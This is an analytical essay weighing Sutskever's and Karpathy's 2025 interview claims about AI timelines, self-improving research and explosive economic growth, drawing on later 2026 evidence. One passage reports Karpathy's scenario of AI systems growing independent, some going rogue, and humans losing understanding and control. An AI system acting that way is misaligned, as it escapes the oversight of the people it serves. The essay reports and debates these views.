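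This would do little harm if models generalized well, that is, if they could apply what they learn to unfamiliar situations. Sutskever illustrates the problem with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations on them.

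The bug story shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. AI companies now rely on models for most of their code, and models that constantly restored old bugs would be of little use to them. Which student does better also depends on the career. The second student is better prepared for a varied working life, but a self-improvement loop needs an AI that is good at AI research in particular. A company could give a model the equivalent of millions of hours of practice at AI research.

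Sutskever's remarks about research taste suggest why this might not be enough. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. A researcher who always trusts the data will abandon good ideas, so Sutskever relies on a prior belief about how AI ought to work, based on simplicity, beauty and what he knows of the brain. It is hard to teach a model this kind of judgment by scoring its experiments, since the scores may be misleading.

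### What people do better

Part of the gap may come from what Sutskever calls a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is over. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands of steps, receives one score at the end and learns nothing before then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If a value function indicates 1,000 steps into a 10,000-step attempt that the approach is hopeless, the model can learn from the mistake in a tenth of the steps.

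Sutskever suspects that emotions do this job in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

Sutskever thinks a model can learn anything without a value function, only more slowly. He sees a more fundamental problem in the fact that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which a better value function wouldn't solve. He says a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make.

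One possible explanation is that evolution had already given people most of the ability. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people also learn these quickly and reliably, he concludes that they may have a better way of learning than models do.

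That doesn't quite follow, because a recent skill can draw on old abilities. Mathematics may use our evolved sense of space and our talent for language. The comparison with a teenager is also a little unfair, because pre-training has to stand in for both evolution and childhood, as Sutskever partly agrees. A pre-trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But it doesn't retain them after the conversation ends, so it still lacks continual learning, the ability to build up lasting skills on the job.

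Sutskever takes people as proof that better learning is possible. He mentions one possible obstacle to reproducing it, that neurons may do more computation than we think.

### What he predicted, and what he didn't

Patel asked when a system would be able to learn as well as a human and then become superhuman. Sutskever said 5 to 20 years, which means late 2030 to late 2045. This range overlaps with the forecasts of Patel and Erdil, who both take the possibility of an explosion seriously.

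Sutskever imagines a system that would still have jobs to learn when it arrived. He compares it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who can go and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel described two ways it might become superintelligent. It could get so good at AI research that it improved its own learning, or copies of it could learn every job in the economy and pool their knowledge. The second way would require no self-improvement in software.

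Patel then asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment. Sutskever answered with a forecast about the economy, without endorsing or rejecting an explosion. He thought rapid growth was likely and very rapid growth possible for some time, especially in countries with friendlier rules. He couldn't say how rapid, because very efficient workers would be entering a big world where many things move slowly.

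Sutskever never said that progress would stop or that AI couldn't improve itself. He expected companies that stuck to current methods to earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not much profit. He didn't reveal what the missing idea might be. He said he had many opinions about it but that researchers could no longer discuss such ideas freely, which makes it hard for others to judge how close he is.

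He expressed his most direct doubt about an explosion when Patel mentioned a common picture of it, a million copies of Sutskever working in a data centre. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently from each other. Epoch AI's model represents this with λ, the exponent on research effort. If λ is 1, a million copies work a million times as fast as one. If it is 0.5, they work 1,000 times as fast, and if it is 0.2, only about 16 times. A low λ also lowers r and could bring it below the threshold of 1. But Sutskever also suggested a remedy, which is to have agents compete on a problem and see each other's work, so that they have a reason to try different approaches.

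Sutskever called self-improving AI the one big idea that every company has been "locked into", again because there are fewer ideas than companies. He thinks they should aim for an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He argues that this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too, and people seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best, and added that it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

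This is a view about what companies should build. An AI that cared about all sentient life might still be excellent at AI research, and Sutskever gave no reason to think it would decline to do any.

### Why a delay could make the change more abrupt

If Sutskever is right, an intelligence explosion can't start until somebody finds the missing idea. But a long wait could make the explosion faster, because companies would keep buying computers in the meantime. If their total computing power doubled every year and each copy of the new learner needed a fixed amount of it, each year of delay would double the number of copies they could run.

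| Years until somebody finds the idea | Copies that companies could run, compared with today | Research speed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |

Nobody knows whether the stock will grow this fast for ten years, but any growth would have an effect in the same direction. The new learner could also start with all the mathematical and programming knowledge in existing models. One discovery might then turn a very knowledgeable assistant into a researcher that learns from its own experience.

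Earlier discoveries suggest how quickly a new one might spread. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years and an enormous increase in computing power. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the idea that a discovery spreads faster when the computers to use it already exist. Sutskever expects something similar with the next discovery. He says other companies won't know how the new system works, but they will know that it is possible.

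He also argues that good ideas don't need the biggest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, used two graphics processors. The transformer paper used at most 64, which he puts at about two of today's. He was explaining how SSI could compete with much richer companies, but if he is right, a shortage of computing power would also hold back automated researchers less, making an intelligence explosion more likely. Patel replied that researchers trusted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. He cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Confirming that an idea works is therefore still expensive, even if coming up with it may not be.

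Sutskever expects a new learner to go through a period of trial and error on the job, so it would probably need some time to become dangerous or even useful. He also expects several such systems to appear at around the same time and to specialise in different kinds of work. Patel pointed out that the first company to have one could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument and said only that his intuition was strongly against it.

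### Showing people the AI

Sutskever's plans for releasing AI have changed. On its website, SSI introduced itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. In the interview, he still saw merit in staying out of the commercial race. But he said that over the past year he had come to see releasing AI incrementally and ahead of time as more important, and that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release.

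His main reason is that people, and he thinks most AI researchers too, find it very hard to imagine AI much more powerful than what they have seen. An essay about such AI won't convince them, so somebody has to show it to them. Patel added an argument close to LeCun's, that aircraft and Linux became safer because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

Sutskever predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce rivals would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. A year later the companies had become more cautious. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which is close to the cap Sutskever had wanted. Hours earlier Dario Amodei, the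 head of Anthropic, had said the company was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

This supports Sutskever's prediction about caution but is harder to reconcile with his view of current methods. As far as outsiders can tell, the AI that alarmed these companies came from improving the same broad approach that he expected to stall.

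### Have current methods petered out?

Sutskever told Patel that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". Three days after the interview, he clarified on X that current scaling will continue to bring improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments, which is partly right, but he had also told Patel that the current approach would continue to improve without becoming the real thing.

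The clarified claim is more plausible but much harder to test, because it predicts that models will get better. The evidence so far goes against the original wording. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Sutskever could answer that the index can't measure the weakness he is worried about, because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks.

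The evidence on what drives progress supports Sutskever more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computation. At that rate, the gains from better algorithms would match a hundredfold increase in computation after about two years and seven months, even without bigger computers.

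Kaplan, whose curves did much to start the age of scaling, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, these Claude models used at most about five times as much computation as GPT-4.

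Sutskever was therefore right that research matters more than sheer size. But Kaplan's statement covers recent years as well as 2026, so research probably produced much of the improvement during the age of scaling too. Sutskever's three periods are a better description of what people in the field were excited about than of what made the models improve. Scale also still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

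None of this shows that anyone has found what Sutskever thinks is missing. Ho and colleagues count as algorithmic progress anything that achieves the same score with less computation, including cleaner data, a better-tuned training run, and even practice tasks that resemble the tests. Many such changes together could give sixfold gains every year without any new principle of learning. No company has announced such a principle, yet the models have improved very quickly. So the evidence of 2026 supports research over scale, but it also weakens the case that progress towards automated research must wait for a new paradigm.

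A better test of Sutskever's claim would measure how much practice a model needs to learn a skill that its developers never trained it on, and whether it keeps the skill afterwards. The Epoch index measures neither, and other evidence is mixed. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which, according to Landymore, sent the mathematical world into disarray. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so knowing all the standard techniques, as the first student does, evidently wasn't enough. Yet the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions were much less reliable when they had to answer related versions consistently. A person who understood the questions would have less of that problem.

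The mathematics matters more here because an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can do AI research, and most of the models' mistakes on the easy questions were visual.

### Waiting for SSI

SSI has published nothing that would let outsiders test Sutskever's alternative. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), published on the day of the interview, said little was known about the company beyond the $3 billion it had raised. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI has since brought its total funding to about $8 billion and employs around 50 people, but has not released a model, product or paper.

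Sutskever made his main public statement of 2026 on 27 July, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would help the company increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said. He had told staff and investors "We have the compute" a year earlier, in a message published by SSI (2025).

The two statements are compatible. He told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to show its ideas worked, and that building the best system takes more. The deal therefore suggests he thinks an idea has worked in small tests. NVIDIA says it invested after getting rare access to the research, which is mildly encouraging, but it also makes the computers SSI will use. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI will probably repay the investment by buying NVIDIA's processors.

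The same article, from 26 August, reported a claim by Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, that the company would launch its first model within days. Some experts speculated that the model could change its own parameters while reading a document, which would be a form of continual learning and perhaps a large part of what Sutskever says is missing. No launch followed, and in mid-November FutureSearch gave SSI a 5 percent chance of showing the public anything before 2027.

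## Evidence from engineering experience: Karpathy's decade of agents

Unlike Sutskever, who thinks AI is missing an idea, Karpathy thought in October 2025 that it was missing a great many ordinary improvements. He thought all of them were achievable and guessed that they would take about ten years. His main precedent was the self-driving car, which he had worked on at Tesla. In December 2025 he changed his mind about what AI agents could already do, but he didn't say whether he still expected the improvements to take ten years.

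### A year or a decade

Several people in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Roytburg (2025) names Nvidia's Jensen Huang among them in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, and the blogger thezvi names OpenAI's Greg Brockman in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Karpathy why he spoke of the decade of agents instead.

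Karpathy said he thought of an agent as an employee or an intern. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but he said nobody could give them an employee's job because "they just don't work". In his view, they weren't intelligent enough, were too limited in handling images, sound and other material besides text, and couldn't operate a computer as a person does. They also lacked continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

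The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard the interview. In his blog post about it, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) explained that he defined agents differently. He meant coding agents that run tools in a loop, which already existed, and he agreed that nobody would build a replacement for a human worker that year. To thezvi, a decade seemed "like an eternity" for useful agents but less strange as a forecast of AGI. After the interview, Karpathy wrote on X that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". In another post, which Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch quotes, he called his timelines five to ten times as pessimistic as those at a San Francisco AI party, but optimistic next to those of the sceptics.

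Patel also asked why Karpathy had said ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy replied that he had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions about AI turned out, and that on average the remaining problems felt like a decade's work. He had also seen researchers attempt agents too early. From about 2013 many trained AI to play Atari games, which he considers a misstep. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Such an agent needs a language model's knowledge to start with, and nobody yet had a suitable model.

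Experience like this is some evidence, but more for the general lesson that agents are hard to build than for any particular number of years. As thezvi points out, progress also tends to be quick once the groundwork exists.

Thezvi's larger objection is to Karpathy's assumption about speed. Karpathy expected AI to change about as much between 2025 and 2035 as it had between 2015 and 2025. Thezvi found this hard to believe because investment was much larger and AI was already speeding up AI research. If research became 20 percent faster every year, ten years' work at the original pace would take about six years. At 50 percent a year, it would take less than four and a half. Karpathy's ten-year estimate is already based on the assumption that AI won't speed up research very much, so it can't also be evidence for that assumption.

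Karpathy did have some direct evidence about AI research from building nanochat, which he had just released. It is about 8,000 lines of code that show how to build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish, and coding agents had been little help with it. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. Patel pointed out that people who expect an intelligence explosion expect AI to automate this kind of work. Karpathy agreed that this was part of the reason for his longer timelines. He said the models were poor at "code that has never been written before", which is what AI researchers need.

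### The march of nines

Karpathy got many of his intuitions from self-driving cars. In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He later spent five years working on it at Tesla, and in October 2025 he said the job still wasn't nearly done. Waymo had few cars and they weren't economical. He also suspected that remote operators were helping the cars more than passengers realised, though he admitted he didn't know the details.

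His explanation is what he calls a march of nines. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on. With n nines, the failure rate is

10^(−n)

Karpathy says each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three of them in five years, which is roughly two years each. At that rate, a system that starts at 90 percent needs four more nines, and eight years, to reach 99.999 percent:

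| Nines | Success rate | Failures | Years since the 90% demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 |

This is why a demonstration can be so misleading. The audience sees a machine that nearly always works and assumes that little work remains.

But the same amount of work need not take the same amount of time. If AI took over more of the work at each stage, so that each nine took half as long as the one before, the four nines would take three years and nine months instead of eight years.

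The number of nines required also depends on the job. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, so a car as good as a person would need between five and six nines per mile. Karpathy thought serious software is at least as demanding, because one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. He made an exception for casual programming, where little depends on the result.

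A lot of AI research seems closer to his exception, because most ideas fail and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. Fortune (2026) reports that when Karpathy let an agent experiment on a small model's training code in March 2026, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. A car with that success rate would be useless. Errors that nobody notices are more serious, such as a bug that makes a bad training method look good, so an automated researcher needs to be much more reliable at checking results than at having ideas.

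### What language models already supply

Patel objected to the comparison with cars. Much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, so that a car would know what to do when, for instance, someone in the road waved it in another direction. Language models, including those that process images, already have much of this. Patel thought using them for a new kind of work might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

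Karpathy only partly agreed. He accepted that a language model is more general than a driving system, but he didn't know how much of the necessary understanding it supplied. He said language models still made many mistakes, and he didn't think they generalized as well as Patel's comparison implied.

Karpathy conceded more on cost. Another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car, and he said that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with physical things. He added that society also has to adapt. Self-driving companies faced laws, insurance and people who put traffic cones on their cars, and he expected AI workers to meet similar obstacles. These could easily slow the use of AI in hospitals or banks, but they would matter much less inside an AI company, where the staff want to use it and no member of the public is in the way.

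### Karpathy's change of mind

In November 2025 Karpathy still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. By December agents wrote about 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to his work in about two decades of programming. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. His example was a video analysis dashboard for his home. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent finished it in 30 minutes and that it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

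80,000 Hours attributes the general change of mood largely to one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and notes that there had been no obvious progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Its explanation is that models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task, until it was quicker to delegate the task than to do it. That fits the march of nines well. If errors compound, one extra nine at each step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, raises the chance of completing a hundred steps from 37 to 90 percent. Progress as steady as Karpathy described can therefore still take agents from nearly useless to very useful within a few months.

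He continued to find faults in agents. In January he said that they made the subtle mistakes of a hasty junior developer, built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone with code that mattered to watch them "like a hawk". In March he told the No Priors podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). When something went wrong, he now tended to blame his own instructions. But in a transcript on the website Versolexis, he said he hadn't given an agent full access to his email and calendar, partly because the technology was still "rough around the edges".

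At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in April, Karpathy said that agents had "really started to actually work" in December, according to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* reports that the firm's Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents at the same event.

In October he told Patel that he could help at a leading AI laboratory but doubted that he would make a unique difference there. By May he had taken a job getting Claude to speed up Anthropic's own research. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative". He may still think AGI is far off, but he has evidently dropped one of his reasons for thinking so, which was that AI is of little use for AI research.

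Karpathy seems not to have withdrawn or repeated the ten-year estimate. He doesn't strictly have to withdraw it, because it was about agents that could do an employee's job, and his later praise is mostly for agents that write software under his direction. But he was wrong about how soon agents would become useful to him, which should lower confidence in the intuition behind the estimate.

### Longer tasks and real work

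The research group METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she had decided that this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had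 too few tasks of that length. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were also getting harder to measure.

The horizon gives a rough estimate of the pace of the march of nines. If every step of a task carries the same risk of failure, one extra nine per step lets a model finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. 80,000 Hours says that the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. A tenfold increase therefore took about 23 months at the old rate, close to the two years per nine that Karpathy's time at Tesla suggests, and takes about 13 months at the newer rate.

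This is only approximate, partly because some parts of the scale are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked, but the best models have long since passed that part of the scale.

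Not all failures come from random slips. METR tested an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over 2 hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those the agent always fails. METR hasn't measured horizons at 99 percent reliability, because that would require many more tasks.

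METR also explains why a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. It compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project, and people who know the project well would often be faster. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

A test from late 2026 comes closer to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Karpathy had a similar test in mind when he compared an agent to an employee or intern, and the best public models still failed it a year after his interview. His estimate of a decade therefore remains possible, but the trend in task length is a reason to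 expect less than that, at least for work that a computer can check.

### Call centres

Karpathy also suggested watching call centres for signs of automation. He thought radiology, which Hinton had expected AI to take over, was a poor choice because radiologists do many different things and deal with patients. Call centre work is simpler, since an employee takes a call, changes some entries in a database and starts again, all on a phone and a computer. Even there, he expected AI to take about 80 percent of the volume while people handled the rest and supervised teams of about five AIs. He would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies might have to rehire some of the staff they had replaced. Patel said there was evidence that companies adopting AI had already begun to do this.

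Call centre jobs are a better measure of how AI spreads through the economy than of how fast it improves. Thousands of companies must buy AI and reorganise their work before they cut many of those jobs. AI companies don't have to wait for that, so AI research could speed up a great deal in the meantime.

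## The historical argument that the explosion is already centuries old

Karpathy's other reason for expecting no sudden change doesn't depend on good agents taking ten years. In October 2025 Patel asked him whether a million copies of him working in parallel would cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual because we're in an intelligence explosion already". He argued that people have been automating work since the Industrial Revolution and using the results to automate more. He sees AI as the next stage of this process and expects economic growth to stay at about 2 percent a year.

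### Tools that build tools

Karpathy takes some of his examples from programming. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, automated part of the job decades ago. Search engines, code editors and autocomplete then helped engineers work faster, and language models now help them build the next language models. He accepts that this is recursive self-improvement but sees no point at which it became a different kind of process.

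His main evidence is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. He looked for AI in the figures, expecting to see growth rise, and couldn't find it. He couldn't find computers or mobile phones either, though he considered them transformative. He argues that new technologies arrive unfinished and spread slowly. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store. By the time a technology has changed daily life, its effects are spread over so many years that they blend into the same GDP growth curve as everything else.

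Karpathy's phrase "business as usual" sounds more comforting than he meant it to. He expects a world full of such AI to be "extremely foreign", and he thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually stop understanding what is happening and lose control of it. Patel objected that losing understanding is different from losing control, since a US president has enormous power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy accepted the distinction but expected people to lose both. He imagined many AI systems competing for different owners and becoming more independent, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. LeCun also expects AI to fight rogue AI, but he finds the idea reassuring. In Karpathy's scenario, each system may still serve somebody while society as a whole no longer gets the outcomes it wants.

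### Constant growth and accelerating growth

If an economy grows exponentially, at a constant rate g, then

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 35 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 years | 1.07 |
| 2% | 35 years | 2 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 5 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 590 |

An economy that moves down the table has a rising growth rate, which Patel calls hyper-exponential growth. Karpathy's figure of 2 percent fits output per person in the richest countries. World output has grown somewhat faster, partly because the population has grown.

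Karpathy seemed to accept both accelerating and steady growth. When Patel asked whether AI would continue the "hyper-exponential trend", he said yes. A few minutes later he confirmed that he expected growth to stay at 2 percent, although he had also said that the exponential would get "extremely vertical". Thezvi complained that Karpathy has to choose between the two.

Karpathy's remarks are more consistent if by an explosion he means only steady exponential growth. At a constant 2 percent a year, the economy adds twice as much each year as it did 35 years earlier, so the line on an ordinary chart keeps getting steeper. A chart drawn in 1950 would also have shown a line that shot up just before the present. Growth at a constant rate isn't the accelerating kind of explosion that Good had in mind.

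### The Industrial Revolution

Patel replied that economic growth has sped up before. By his figures, it rose from about 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent with the Industrial Revolution, and AI could cause another tenfold rise, to 20 percent. Karpathy said this assumed a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution was the precedent, and that it hadn't required a sudden jump either. He said a close look at 1770 or 1870 would have revealed no single magical invention, even though growth was becoming much faster.

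Karpathy said he was "a little bit suspicious" of this, because records from before the Industrial Revolution are not very good. He added that he had no strong opinion.

Even if his suspicion is right, growth can't always have been about 2 percent a year. If income per person had grown at that rate from 1300 to 1800, people in 1300 would have had about one 20,000th of the income of people in 1800. Most people in 1800 were poor, so nobody could have survived on so little.

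The exact figures are much less certain. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew 0.1 percent a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the 19th century and an average of 2.8 percent in the 20th. The doubling time therefore fell from nearly 700 years to 139, then 37, then 25. But many long-run estimates rely on a 1978 atlas of world population whose compilers often guessed a region's population from their impression of its economy. An economist who uses population to measure economic growth is partly measuring those impressions.

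England has some of the best records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to estimate productivity there from 1250 to 1870. When the amount of land is fixed and methods don't improve, more workers mean lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, a period of frequent plagues, the population halved and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, so productivity can't have grown much in between. Then wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that people were finding better ways to produce things.

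They estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the last figure is only about half a percent a year. Output grew faster than productivity, largely because steam power made production less dependent on land.

These estimates also give Karpathy reason to be suspicious. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, while in an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark it was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

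Growth became much faster, as Patel says, but it started slowly, so Karpathy is right to doubt that there was a jump. The slow start also weakens Karpathy's own test. He couldn't find computers or the iPhone in GDP, but nobody could have found the steam engine in a chart of annual GDP either, and growth still eventually became many times faster. His test therefore doesn't show that growth can't change speed. If AI changes growth as slowly as steam did, though, his forecast could still hold for the rest of his life.

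### Billions of extra workers

Patel's other argument is that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is labour itself. Start-up founders always say they need more talented people, and true AGI would supply billions of them. He said nobody would have to work out how to fit them into the economy, just as nobody has to do this for a clever immigrant who arrives and starts a company.

Karpathy answered that computers are labour too. Calculating was once a job, machines took it over, and growth didn't change. That is a good reply to the claim that automating labour must raise growth. But the people who had done calculations could move to work that computers couldn't do, whereas Patel is imagining a machine that could also do the new jobs. Karpathy doubts that such a machine will appear all at once. He expects AI that does some things, fails at others and spreads gradually. They disagree,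 then, about how general AI will be, which they can't learn from economic history.

Patel also mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10 percent or more a year for decades. Tamay Besiroglu makes a similar point about catch-up growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Matt Clancy. These places show that people can build factories, housing and power stations fast enough for the economy to double about every seven years. They don't show that the world's leading economies could grow at that rate, because they could copy technology and buy machines that already existed. If AI supplied the ideas, construction would not necessarily hold growth down to 2 percent.

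Karpathy found this hard to judge. He told Patel that he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", and later that he understood the argument but didn't feel it intuitively.

### One change or a long acceleration

Whether the Industrial Revolution is a useful precedent depends partly on what caused it. It may have been a single transition from slow to fast growth, or one stretch of a much longer acceleration, in which case the same forces might raise growth again.

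In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence for the longer acceleration. He is confident that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition fits the data at least as well as a long-standing trend. He considers most of the earlier data extremely unreliable. One influential series of population estimates, for example, appears to depend on a single speculative source for everything between 10,000 BC and 400 BC.

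The economist David Roodman answered in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Let y be world output, and suppose that

growth rate ∝ y^B

Growth is exponential if B is 0. Garfinkel tested the version in which B is 1, where the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Roodman pointed out that any B above 0 makes growth accelerate and, if the trend continues, eventually makes output infinite. He estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

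Roodman (2026) fits a model of this kind, with random shocks, to the long-run record. Taken literally, the fit makes an explosion of world output almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. But growth has slowed since 1970, even though world output has more than quadrupled and, with B at 0.55, the growth rate should have more than doubled. Roodman concludes more cautiously that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

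A fall in family size plausibly explains why the acceleration stopped. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, while growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for about 150. For most of those 10,000 years, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra people.

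Davidson explains what this implies in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so constant growth requires an exponentially growing population. In the notation used earlier for AI research, growth settles at

r × growth rate of research effort

Suppose r is 0.5 for the whole economy. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, output per person grows by 2 percent. If AI made research effort grow by 40 percent a year, output per person would grow by 20 percent. Output could also pay for more computers, which would run more AI researchers and restore the old feedback. Patel was making this argument when he said that AI could bring back the population growth that once drove acceleration.

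The same theory offers a good defence of Karpathy's view. If ideas keep getting harder to find, people need better and better tools just to maintain 2 percent growth. Computers and search engines may have been such tools, and AI could be the next. But growth stays constant only if the new tools are just good enough to cancel the rising difficulty, and there is no obvious reason why AI would be no better than that if it can do most of the research.

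In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right. The history shows that growth can become much faster, but not that it is due to do so again.

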